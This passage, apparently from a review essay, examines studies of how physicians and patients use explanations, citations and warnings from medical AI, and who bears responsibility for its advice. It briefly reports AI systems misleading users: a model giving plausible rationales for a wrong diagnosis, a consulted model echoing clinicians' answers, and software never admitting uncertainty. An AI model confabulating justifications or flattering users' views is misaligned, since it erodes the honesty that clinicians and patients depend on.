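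The participants identified 10% of the infections with the Centor Score and 60% to 62% with the AI, whichever explanation they saw. The improvement is large, but each participant saw only two infected patients under each condition. The score also gave infected patients only an 11% to 17% chance of strep throat, whereas the AI displayed the word "positive", and much of the gain may come from that difference. No group saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, so nobody can tell how much the explanations contributed.

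The "AI" was a mock-up, and the researchers had made all its predictions correct, so the experiment measured only whether participants accepted correct advice. They agreed with it in 76% of cases when they saw similar throats and in 63% when they saw feature attributions.

Participants' stated trust did not match their behavior. They agreed with the AI more often than with the Centor Score, but those who saw accuracy figures or feature attributions reported trusting the AI less than the score. They also ordered more confirmatory tests for healthy patients, in 51% of cases with feature attributions compared with 30% with the score. A hospital that surveys its physicians about trust could easily misjudge how much the software influences them.

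### Reasoning in prose

Written reasoning gives physicians more to check than a heat map does. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations with 101 American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

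The radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, 7.2 points more than those who saw the short answer and 9.7 points more than those who saw the list. Neither the short answer nor the list significantly improved accuracy over working alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's mistakes.

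Their own figures only partly support this. The table gives the share of cases in which the radiologist's diagnosis matched the model's first choice.

| Format | Right diagnosis, correct explanation | Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

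Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses far less often with step-by-step reasoning than with the list, but no less often than with the short answer. They also agreed with right diagnoses no less often when the reasoning was incorrect. Perhaps they recognised the right diagnosis themselves and ignored the reasoning. If they had relied on it, they should have agreed less often when it contained errors.

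The model also gave better advice when it reasoned step by step. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 for the short answer and 13 for the first diagnosis on the list. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, physicians' accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. They argue that this restriction removes cases where the advice could have made the most difference, and another analysis that adjusted for correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning. The result is promising, but part of the benefit probably came from the model's more accurate diagnoses rather than its explanations.

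The list's poor results are surprising, because physicians themselves reason by comparing possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others. This would make the "best of a bad lot" problem worse. But the list's first choice was wrong in more cases than the other formats' answers, and some of these wrong answers may have misled radiologists whatever the format. The researchers did not record what each radiologist would have said before seeing the advice, so they could not calculate the two reliance measures.

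In a larger study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), fluent explanations affected physicians and laypeople differently. The researchers asked 623 laypeople to tell melanoma from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians to name the skin disease in a photograph, a much harder task. Everyone saw an image classifier's prediction and its confidence, and some also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation.

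A different model, GPT-4V, wrote these explanations after the classifier had made its prediction, so the reasons in them played no part in producing the advice. GPT-4V was therefore in the position of the rhetorician that Lim and colleagues describe. In one case the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V gave a plausible reason for the wrong answer by pointing out that the two halves of the mole did not match.

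Laypeople found such explanations persuasive whether the classifier was right or wrong. When it was right, a written explanation raised their accuracy by 13.4 points, compared with 8.6 for the prediction alone. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the explanation and 14.6 with the prediction alone. The explanation still helped on average because the classifier was right in 10 of every 12 cases. If these effects stayed the same, the explanation would be worse than the prediction alone when the classifier was right in fewer than about 58% of cases.

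The physicians did best with the prediction alone, which raised the share of cases in which their first choice was correct by 25.8 percentage points. The written explanation raised it by 17.7 points, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Wrong predictions hardly lowered the physicians' accuracy in any format. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu told MIT News that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while laypeople use the explanation to form an opinion.

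This may be true, but it could also be that the physicians had few right answers to lose. Without AI, their first choice was right in only 11.5% of cases, so a wrong prediction could rarely lead them to abandon a right answer. To measure resistance to bad advice, researchers need cases that physicians can get right on their own.

Better evidence that expertise matters comes from 320 medical students who did the same task and relied on the AI more than the physicians did. Xu and colleagues classified participants as deferential if they gave right answers only when the AI was right. Deferential participants were more common among the students and had been less accurate before seeing any advice. The definition accounts for part of this pattern, because a physician who was usually wrong could look deferential even while ignoring the AI completely. With an 11.5% chance of being right on each image,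 such a physician would miss both of two images with wrong AI predictions 78% of the time.

One clear benefit of written explanations was that the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI, with a correlation of 0.49 instead of 0.08. This can help physicians decide when to ask a colleague.

### Citations that seem to support the answer

Citations should make advice easier to check. Chanda and colleagues built CORA, a system that answers questions by searching guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and shows the passages it used. They recruited 46 physicians from 21 countries who treat skin diseases and gave each 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the physician answered alone, saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and then gave a final answer.

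With CORA's advice, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Their relative AI reliance was 64.3% and their relative self-reliance 64.6%, so they neither followed CORA blindly nor ignored it. Both figures varied sharply with how the physicians judged the citations.

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
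|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice after a wrong first answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues think a source can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question, and physicians did not reliably notice when that fact was missing. If PE-TER cited a guideline that recommends anticoagulants for embolism in general, Dr. Parker might likewise overlook that it does not address small outer clots separately.

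But telling physicians to ignore citations would be a mistake. Among disagreements where either the physician or CORA was right, CORA was right in 121 of the 144 with a seemingly supportive citation (84%) and 50 of the 75 without one (67%). By being sceptical in those 75 cases, physicians kept 23 right answers but missed 33 chances to correct wrong ones. They need to be more sceptical of some citations and less sceptical of some advice without them, which is harder than being more careful in general.

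The experiment also can't show that citations caused the physicians to change their minds. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive citations. The physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have read the cited passages more generously. The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. Since nobody answered the questions a second time without CORA, some of the overall improvement may come from having a second try.

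### A language model as a consulted colleague

In these experiments, physicians received an explanation and then decided. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) used a procedure closer to a consultation. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse a case, compare its analysis with the clinician's, and list where the two agreed and disagreed. A table showed the source of each diagnosis and the main points for and against it. The clinician could then discuss the case with the system.

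Seventy American clinicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked on up to six cases in an hour. Twenty-seven saw the AI's opinion first. The other 43 began with ordinary resources such as medical databases and Google, wrote down their answers, and then consulted the AI. Physicians graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps without knowing which answers had involved AI.

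Clinicians who consulted the AI first scored 85%. The 43 who consulted it second scored 75% on their first answers, using ordinary resources alone, and 82% after consulting the AI. Some of that improvement could come from reconsidering the case, but this does not explain the higher score of the AI-first group, whom the researchers had assigned at random. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's score.

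In an earlier trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave physicians an ordinary language model for the same cases, but the physicians' scores did not improve significantly. Everett and colleagues attribute the difference to the collaborative design. This is plausible, but their participants were also more used to AI. Only 8% had never used a generative model, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. To isolate the effect of the written comparison, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to a system with or without it.

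Some consultations in the trial involved little discussion. Of the 43 clinicians who consulted the AI second, 14 wrote nothing to it beyond the case and their own answers. All 14 still changed an answer after reading its analysis. They may have found its criticisms convincing or simply adopted its diagnoses.

Some clinicians argued with the system. One objected that it had wrongly described a patient as having a fever, when the temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C). The system agreed and explained that the patient had felt feverish but did not meet the definition of fever. This is a small exchange of reasons, and the clinician was right, but a model that agrees with every objection would have given the same reply. The trial's scores also do not show whether such exchanges improved the diagnoses.

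Among the clinicians who consulted the AI second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after seeing its advice. Everett and colleagues did not plant any errors in the advice, so the trial provides little evidence about what would happen with a less accurate model.

### Planted errors and warnings

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave six cases to 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

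Physicians who received flawed advice scored 73.3%, while those who received the original advice scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Training and free choice did not protect the physicians from bad advice.

However, the trial does not show how much of this loss is due to automation bias. Both groups had access to AI, and the original advice was presumably useful, so physicians given flawed advice could have scored lower because the errors misled them or because they lacked the help the other group had. A third group without AI would have separated these two effects.

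A second trial tested warnings as a remedy. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw two warnings. One showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. The other showed a rating of the advice's accuracy for the case at hand, as a number and a traffic light. This rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

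The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic light probably helped more than the general accuracy figure, because it could distinguish the flawed cases from the others, but the trial tested both together. The traffic light also depends on the three rating models detecting ChatGPT's mistakes. If they tended to make the same mistakes, a green light would make those mistakes more convincing.

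A red light next to PE-TER's recommendation would give Dr. Parker a reason to check it, but would not show whether the problem was the comparison group, the old bleed or something else. The warning can improve her decision, but she would still have to find a medical reason before she could explain to her patient why she had rejected the advice.

### Why the results differ

These experiments seem to support opposite conclusions about whether explanations help. Written reasoning helped radiologists, offered primary care physicians no clear advantage over a prediction alone, and made laypeople more vulnerable to mistakes. Several differences between the experiments help explain these mixed results.

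The effect of advice depends heavily on how accurate physicians are without it. The clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues were right 73% of the time without advice, so wrong advice could noticeably lower their accuracy. The primary care physicians who judged skin photographs were rarely right without help, so right advice could raise their accuracy a lot, while wrong advice could hardly lower it. Comparing the two groups therefore does not show that primary care physicians are better than hospital clinicians at resisting wrong AI advice.

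The results also depend on how often the advice is wrong. The AI made no mistakes in the strep throat experiment, was wrong in about a fifth of the skin cases, and gave some of Qazi's physicians flawed advice in half their cases. An explanation that makes people follow any advice looks excellent in the strep throat experiment and dangerous in Qazi's. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting the two reliance measures separately, as Chanda and colleagues do, because neither measure depends directly on how often the system is right.

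Expertise helps when it enables a physician to check an explanation. A radiologist can compare a sentence about a mass behind the eye with the scan, whereas a layperson who reads that a mole has an irregular border may start to see one. But expertise doesn't always protect physicians from wrong advice. The physicians who answered CORA's questions worked with skin diseases every day, yet most of them abandoned right answers when CORA was wrong and its advice came with citations that seemed to support it.

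The format of an explanation determines what a physician can check. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, and the physician has to work out what that means. Step-by-step reasoning links findings to a diagnosis, so she can disagree with a particular link. A list offers alternatives but may discourage her from thinking of more. A citation lets her compare the answer with a source, but she has to read closely enough to notice whether the passage addresses the same question.

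Whether the physician or the AI goes first has a less clear effect than Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement, which puts the physician first, would suggest. In the skin experiment, some participants saw the AI's prediction before giving any answer and then reconsidered without it, while others answered first and then saw the prediction. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups, but deference was generally higher when the AI's prediction came first. Among physicians, the share who were deferential rose most with written explanations, by 19 percentage points. The increases among laypeople were not statistically significant.

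In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the group that consulted the AI first did slightly better overall, though not significantly, and scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. This difference may be due to how independent the AI's advice was, rather than to the order itself. Clinicians who went first pasted their answers into the system, which tended to echo them, as Lopez and colleagues also found. Those who consulted the AI first received a real second opinion.

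Neither experiment had physicians record a diagnosis and then consult a conversational system without including that diagnosis in the prompt. This design would avoid both problems.

### Whether anyone exchanged reasons

A physician who becomes more accurate with explained advice may have understood a good argument or may just have followed a system that is right more often than she is. In the trials of CORA, of GPT-4 as a consulted colleague and of GPT-4 for radiologists, physicians with AI did no better on average than the AI alone. If they had combined the best reasons from both sides, they might have done better than either could separately. They may have exchanged reasons without achieving this, but their scores are no evidence that the exchange added anything.

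The comparison with bare predictions supports the same conclusion. A bare prediction can be good evidence, but it gives physicians no reasons. Even so, most of the neurosurgeons' improvement in accuracy came from the prediction, and the primary care physicians improved at least as much without a written explanation as with one.

An explanation can also change a physician's mind without containing a good reason. In the skin experiment, the written explanations that misled laypeople described features that were only partly present or hard to see in the photograph. The radiologists accepted correct diagnoses about as often whether or not the step-by-step reasoning contained errors. In cases like these, a physician may reach the correct answer without ever examining the argument.

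To find out whether physicians respond to the reasons given for advice, researchers would need to keep the advice the same and change only the quality of the argument for it. Chanda and colleagues propose a version of this with citations. They would pair right and wrong answers with sources that support them, sources merely on the same topic, sources that contradict them, or no sources. If physicians were responding to reasons, they would follow an answer more often when its source supported it, and a source merely on the same topic would have little effect.

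That experiment would test how physicians respond to a machine's reasons, but in an exchange the machine must also respond to theirs. Testing an exchange would therefore require one group of physicians to argue with the system and another to discuss the same cases with a human colleague. Comparing the groups would show whether arguing with the machine corrects as many mistakes as arguing with a person, and whether it introduces more.

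## What clinicians and patients ask for and how they use explanations

In the experiments, researchers showed people explanations and measured the effects, but in a clinic a physician can leave the explanation closed, and the patient may never learn that it exists. Interviews, surveys and observation give a better idea of who wants explanations and when. They are poor evidence of whether an explanation is faithful or improves decisions, but they are relevant to whether someone is accountable for a reason, because that depends partly on whom physicians and patients hold responsible.

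### When clinicians open an explanation

Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 16 clinicians who treat people with HIV in South Carolina. Nine were physicians, nurse practitioners or pharmacists, and the others included social workers and a case manager. Each thought aloud while looking at three simulated patients in a prototype system. The prototype showed each patient's risk of viral failure, when treatment no longer controls the virus, and used LIME to show which features had influenced the model. The risk levels were fixed for illustration, so the clinicians were judging a design rather than a working system.

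One clinician would open the explanation only if the system rated a patient as high-risk and the clinician thought the risk was lower. This clinician had little interest in the exact weight of each risk factor. Another wanted the weights and imagined using them to see how much of a patient's risk came from drug use, missed medication and homelessness, so that a social worker could look for housing.

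Such differences seem to be common. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, clinicians rated how understandable and useful they found three kinds of explanation, including SHAP. No two clinicians reached a kappa of 0.4 for any of the three, where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A hospital is therefore unlikely to find one format that suits everybody.

LIME could show the clinician who thought of housing that homelessness had raised the model's estimate, but not whether finding the patient a home would lower the risk. The clinicians could fill this gap themselves. One pointed out that a homeless patient has nowhere to receive medication. Another asked when staff had recorded a patient's drug use, since such entries can be years old, and even an attribution that is faithful to the model may rest on outdated information.

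Physicians who open an explanation only when they disagree with the AI save time, but they won't catch mistakes that they and the AI both make. In the earlier example of 100 diagnoses with shared errors, such a physician would open 4 explanations and none of the 8 that accompany a shared mistake.

There is very little evidence from routine care on how often clinicians open explanations. *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* reports that over three weeks in 2020, the hospital's software displayed the model's scores in 1,122 patient lists, and staff opened 3,374 summary reports on single patients. These figures don't concern explanations, and they don't show whether anyone opened a report because of the score. A more useful log would record what the physician thought before seeing the advice, whether she opened the explanation, and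 what she did next.

### How physicians use AI information about sepsis

Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, studied the treatment of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Before introducing any AI, they accompanied six intensive care teams in four hospitals on morning rounds. Nurses and trainees described each patient and recommended a treatment, the group discussed it, and a senior clinician approved it. This is close to the exchange that Kempt and Nagel describe, although these were teaching hospitals, where discussion is part of the training.

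Sivaraman and colleagues then asked 25 physicians in advanced training to think aloud about four complicated cases, three of them with AI information. The physicians had to decide on fluids, diuretics (drugs that remove fluid) and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Depending on the case, they saw risk estimates, treatment recommendations, unusual features of the patient, or what earlier clinicians had done for similar patients.

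The physicians agreed and disagreed in several ways:

- **Confirmation.** The physician already had a plan, and the AI made her more confident in it.
- **Acceptance.** The physician had no plan yet and adopted the AI's. Physicians rarely accepted advice that contradicted their first assessment, and did so only after finding a new explanation of the case themselves.
- **Justified rejection.** The physician worked out why the advice was wrong. One rejected a suggestion to withhold vasopressors and, while arguing against it, thought of a kidney complication of liver disease that made the drugs more appropriate.
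- **Adaptation.** The physician changed the plan, for example by waiting to see whether fluids worked before adding the recommended drug.

In a justified rejection, the physician gives reasons for her objection, but the software does not reply. Stating the objection may help her understand the patient better, even if the advice was bad. However, Sivaraman and colleagues did not score the decisions as right or wrong, so the physicians' new reasons may sometimes have been mistaken.

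Some of the AI information changed physicians' decisions even though it contained no medical argument. For one patient, 12 of the 19 physicians who saw diuretics mentioned on the screen considered them, compared with 1 of the 6 who worked without AI. Nine of the 12 gave them. Another physician was about to give diuretics, noticed that almost no earlier clinician had done so for similar patients, and looked for another way to deal with the excess fluid. Colleagues' usual practice is some evidence of what works, but it doesn't give physicians a reason they can question.

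The item most like a feature attribution was a list of features that the patient shared with similar patients. Sivaraman and colleagues saw no sign that it influenced anyone. A list of the patient's unusual features had more influence. It flagged one patient's history of heart valve disease, and four of the five physicians who saw it checked further, decided that the problem had resolved, and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. The two lists always appeared together and only in about a dozen decisions, so this is weak evidence against feature attributions in general. But it suggests that physicians look for what is unusual about a patient, which a list of the most typical features leaves out.

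### An expert, a peer or a weaker colleague

Physicians who use AI also disagree about what kind of adviser it is. For *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 clinicians who look for melanoma, mostly in Australia and New Zealand. Seven were melanographers, who photograph and screen patients' skin. Twenty-five of the 30 had used AI tools in research or clinical work.

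Some clinicians thought an AI tool could act as an expert guide for less experienced colleagues. One general practitioner compared it to having another person in the room, with the knowledge of a whole swarm. A dermatologist thought of it as "a less expert colleague, perhaps". Only a peer's opinion deserves the same weight as one's own, so these clinicians would draw different conclusions from the same disagreement with the tool. A hospital could partly settle how much weight to give the tool by measuring how accurate the tool and the hospital's clinicians are on the same lesions.

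The clinicians often made up their own minds first and then used the AI for reassurance. They asked it for a second opinion only in the few cases that left them unsure. Even then, one dermatologist would remove a worrying lesion that the AI or a colleague called benign. This is reasonable because removal is the cautious choice, but it also supports the suspicion that physicians do not always settle disagreements with one another by exchanging reasons.

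Another dermatologist described switching the AI off and comparing photographs by hand because the software circled every tiny change. Three experienced melanographers said that new staff, by contrast, relied on the tool to guide them. If that is typical, the people who follow the advice most are the least able to check it. But this evidence comes from clinicians' accounts of themselves and their colleagues, without direct observation of their work.

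### Clinicians who put validation first

One dermatologist in the same interviews said that before using an AI tool, they would need to know how the developers had collected their images and designed the algorithm, how well it detected melanoma, and how often it raised false alarms. They would also need to know where it failed and whether anyone had validated it in clinical use, but they did not list an explanation of each output.

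Other clinicians have similar priorities. Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, surveyed 51 patients at a hospital in Liège, Belgium, and interviewed 16 patients and 11 physicians in depth. Patients had trouble understanding where the AI's information came from, whereas physicians worried about the AI's reliability, validation and clinical relevance. One radiologist complained that the software would never admit that it didn't know.

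*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* calls this preference for proven accuracy the "Validation View". Clinicians who lean towards it have a strong case. Before a hospital buys a tool, its physicians need to know how often it is wrong, and they cannot learn that from individual explanations, however many they read. The experiments also give little reason to expect explanations to reliably expose mistakes.

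But physicians need different information at different times. The dermatologist was considering whether to adopt a tool, while the HIV clinician wanted an explanation when a prediction about a particular patient looked wrong. Detailed validation can also help in the second case by showing how the tool performs for similar patients, but it cannot show whether the tool used a particular fact about this patient.

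Physicians also have to justify the treatment afterwards. British health professionals in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* recognised that complex models can be more accurate than transparent ones. They asked how they could defend a decision to a patient or a court if they did not understand the advice behind it.

### Whether patients prefer accuracy or explanation

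The largest survey to ask patients directly is Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*. In 2023, 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries filled in a questionnaire, usually in a radiology department. Of those who answered the question, 70.2% preferred an AI system with high accuracy and a comprehensible path to its decision over one with higher accuracy and an incomprehensible path. That share ranged from 63% in Asia to 81% in South America.

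The question did not specify how much accuracy patients would give up. Someone who imagined one more missed cancer in a thousand could sensibly choose the explanation, but might not if it were three in a hundred. About 72% of the patients reported little or no knowledge of AI, and the hospitals did not choose respondents at random.

In a conjoint survey, people choose between hypothetical systems that differ in several features at once, and researchers infer from those choices how much each feature mattered. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Toh, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports one with 596 people in Singapore. Who bears responsibility accounted for 31.5% of the total weight, explainability for 27.7%, and the quality of the AI's suggestions for only about 9%. Responsibility also ranked first and explainability second in an earlier Danish survey that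 used the same method.

It would be a mistake to conclude that people in Singapore hardly care whether the AI is right. The weight of a feature is

importance = gap between its best and worst option ÷ sum of these gaps for all features

where the gaps measure how strongly people prefer one option to the other. For quality, the worst option was an AI "as good as a doctor's". Suppose the gap for quality is 20 points and the gaps for everything else add up to 180. Quality then counts for 10%. If adding an AI that is worse than a doctor widened its gap to 120 points, quality would count for 40%, although nobody's values had changed.

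An American survey did include bad AI. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 adults to choose between hypothetical visits in which an AI system diagnoses a rash. The table shows how much some features raised the chance that people would choose a visit.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Increase in percentage points |
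|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| A clinician is present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| Training data represent the US population | No information about the data | 11.9 |
| FDA approval | No approval | 11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | 7.8 |

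Performance mattered most in the American survey, but an explanation was not among the options. The Singapore survey gave people no chance to reject an inaccurate system. Neither survey can therefore show how much accuracy patients would give up for an explanation.

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites two further studies with conflicting results. In a conjoint survey, dermatology patients gave explainability more weight (26.6%) than accuracy (20.6%), and those who had used AI before cared even more about explainability. In British citizens' juries, where members of the public hear evidence and deliberate, 86% to 92% preferred the more accurate system for health care, but they preferred the more explainable one for uses such as criminal justice.

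The jurors and the hospital patients in 43 countries both had to choose between accuracy and explanation, and most of the patients chose explanation. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* emphasises that the jurors had to choose explicitly, but this is unlikely to explain why their answer differed, since the patients had to choose too. A likelier reason is that the jurors had time to consider what lower accuracy would mean for patients. Their answer should carry more weight when a health service decides which tools to buy, but it is less informative about what a frightened patient wants to hear from a physician.

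### Stated preferences and actual influence

People are also unreliable judges of how explanations affect them. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* describes an experiment by Nagendran and colleagues on doctors' prescriptions. AI advice strongly influenced the doctors, but adding an explanation did not increase its influence. The doctors' estimates of how much the explanation had influenced them did not correlate with its actual influence.

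This result matters for the sepsis study, in which many physicians agreed with the AI information but denied that it had affected their decision. Sivaraman and colleagues did not count these cases as confirmation, so if the physicians were wrong about what affected them, the study understates the AI's influence.

Questionnaires about trust are also hard to compare because studies define trust differently or not at all. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies of trust in medical AI. Only 15 defined trust, each differently. One study found that explanations did not increase the trust of biochemistry staff, while in others clinicians named explainability among the things that would make them trust AI. Both may be true, since people can want an explanation without trusting the system more once they have it.

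Preferences still matter. A patient who wants to know why a physician recommends a drug may be owed an answer even if it doesn't change the treatment. But a survey in which most people ask for explanations cannot show that explanations make care safer.

### Who answers for a second opinion

In *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, Maris, Koçar and colleagues (2024) asked patients whether AI advice could be a second opinion. They interviewed 15 people in the Netherlands and 9 in Germany who had an implanted defibrillator or a heart condition that might require one. The device can stop a deadly heart rhythm with an electric shock, but about one patient in ten has a serious complication after the operation. The patients considered four scenarios in which AI played a growing part in the decision to implant a defibrillator.

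Some patients accepted that AI could provide a second opinion, but others strongly disagreed. One man argued that a second opinion requires another doctor or scientist to look at the same data and reach a view. He thought the AI's output was just more data for the cardiologist, like a blood test. Maris and colleagues take his point to be that only a second human doctor can bear the moral responsibility that a second opinion involves. This is very close to Kempt and Nagel's position, although he had no philosophical theory to defend.

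AI may still be useful in a disagreement without being a second opinion, just as a blood test can counter a doctor's convictions without being one. One woman, who had come to doubt whether all her treatments, including her defibrillator, had been necessary, wanted AI to counter her doctors' convictions "a little bit".

The patients mostly wanted doctors, not themselves, to understand the system. Several would want to question the AI about its reasoning only if no doctor were there to do it for them, a scenario that all 24 rejected. Above all, they wanted to see its track record. Patient associations and heart foundations helped to recruit them, so they may have been more engaged than most patients, but larger surveys point the same way:

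- Busch and colleagues found that 72.9% of patients wanted AI and physicians to make the diagnosis together, with physicians deciding. Only 6.6% wanted physicians to work without AI, and 4.4% wanted AI to work alone.
- In *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance*, a survey about AI that examines prostate tissue, 82% of patients and all nine clinicians rated it important to know who had ultimate responsibility. No other factor scored higher with patients.
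- Clinicians in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, a study of software that reads heart tracings, also believed that patients want accurate systems and a clinician who is responsible for what happens.

A patient in Liège said, "There has to be a physician behind it." But a physician can be responsible for a decision without being able to explain the reasons for the advice behind it. If Dr. Parker prescribes the full dose, she is responsible for prescribing it, but she may be unable to tell her patient why PE-TER gave the old bleed so little weight. Koshmanova and colleagues report the same difficulty for radiologists, who would be liable for decisions based on software they can neither modify nor audit. Some of the HIV prescribers also worried about liability.

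Dr. Parker can take responsibility for a reason once she has checked and adopted it, as with the note left by the dead colleague. But if the reason is a judgement about which risk is worse, she can check it only by weighing the risks herself, and then she is giving her own opinion rather than passing on a second opinion.

The manufacturer and the hospital could share responsibility with the doctor, the manufacturer for the choice of comparison group and the hospital for using PE-TER on patients unlike those in that group. Respondents to the Singapore survey could assign responsibility only to the doctor or to the AI system. Their clear preference for the doctor therefore shows that people do not want to hold a machine responsible, but it leaves open whether they want the doctor to be solely responsible for the system's advice.
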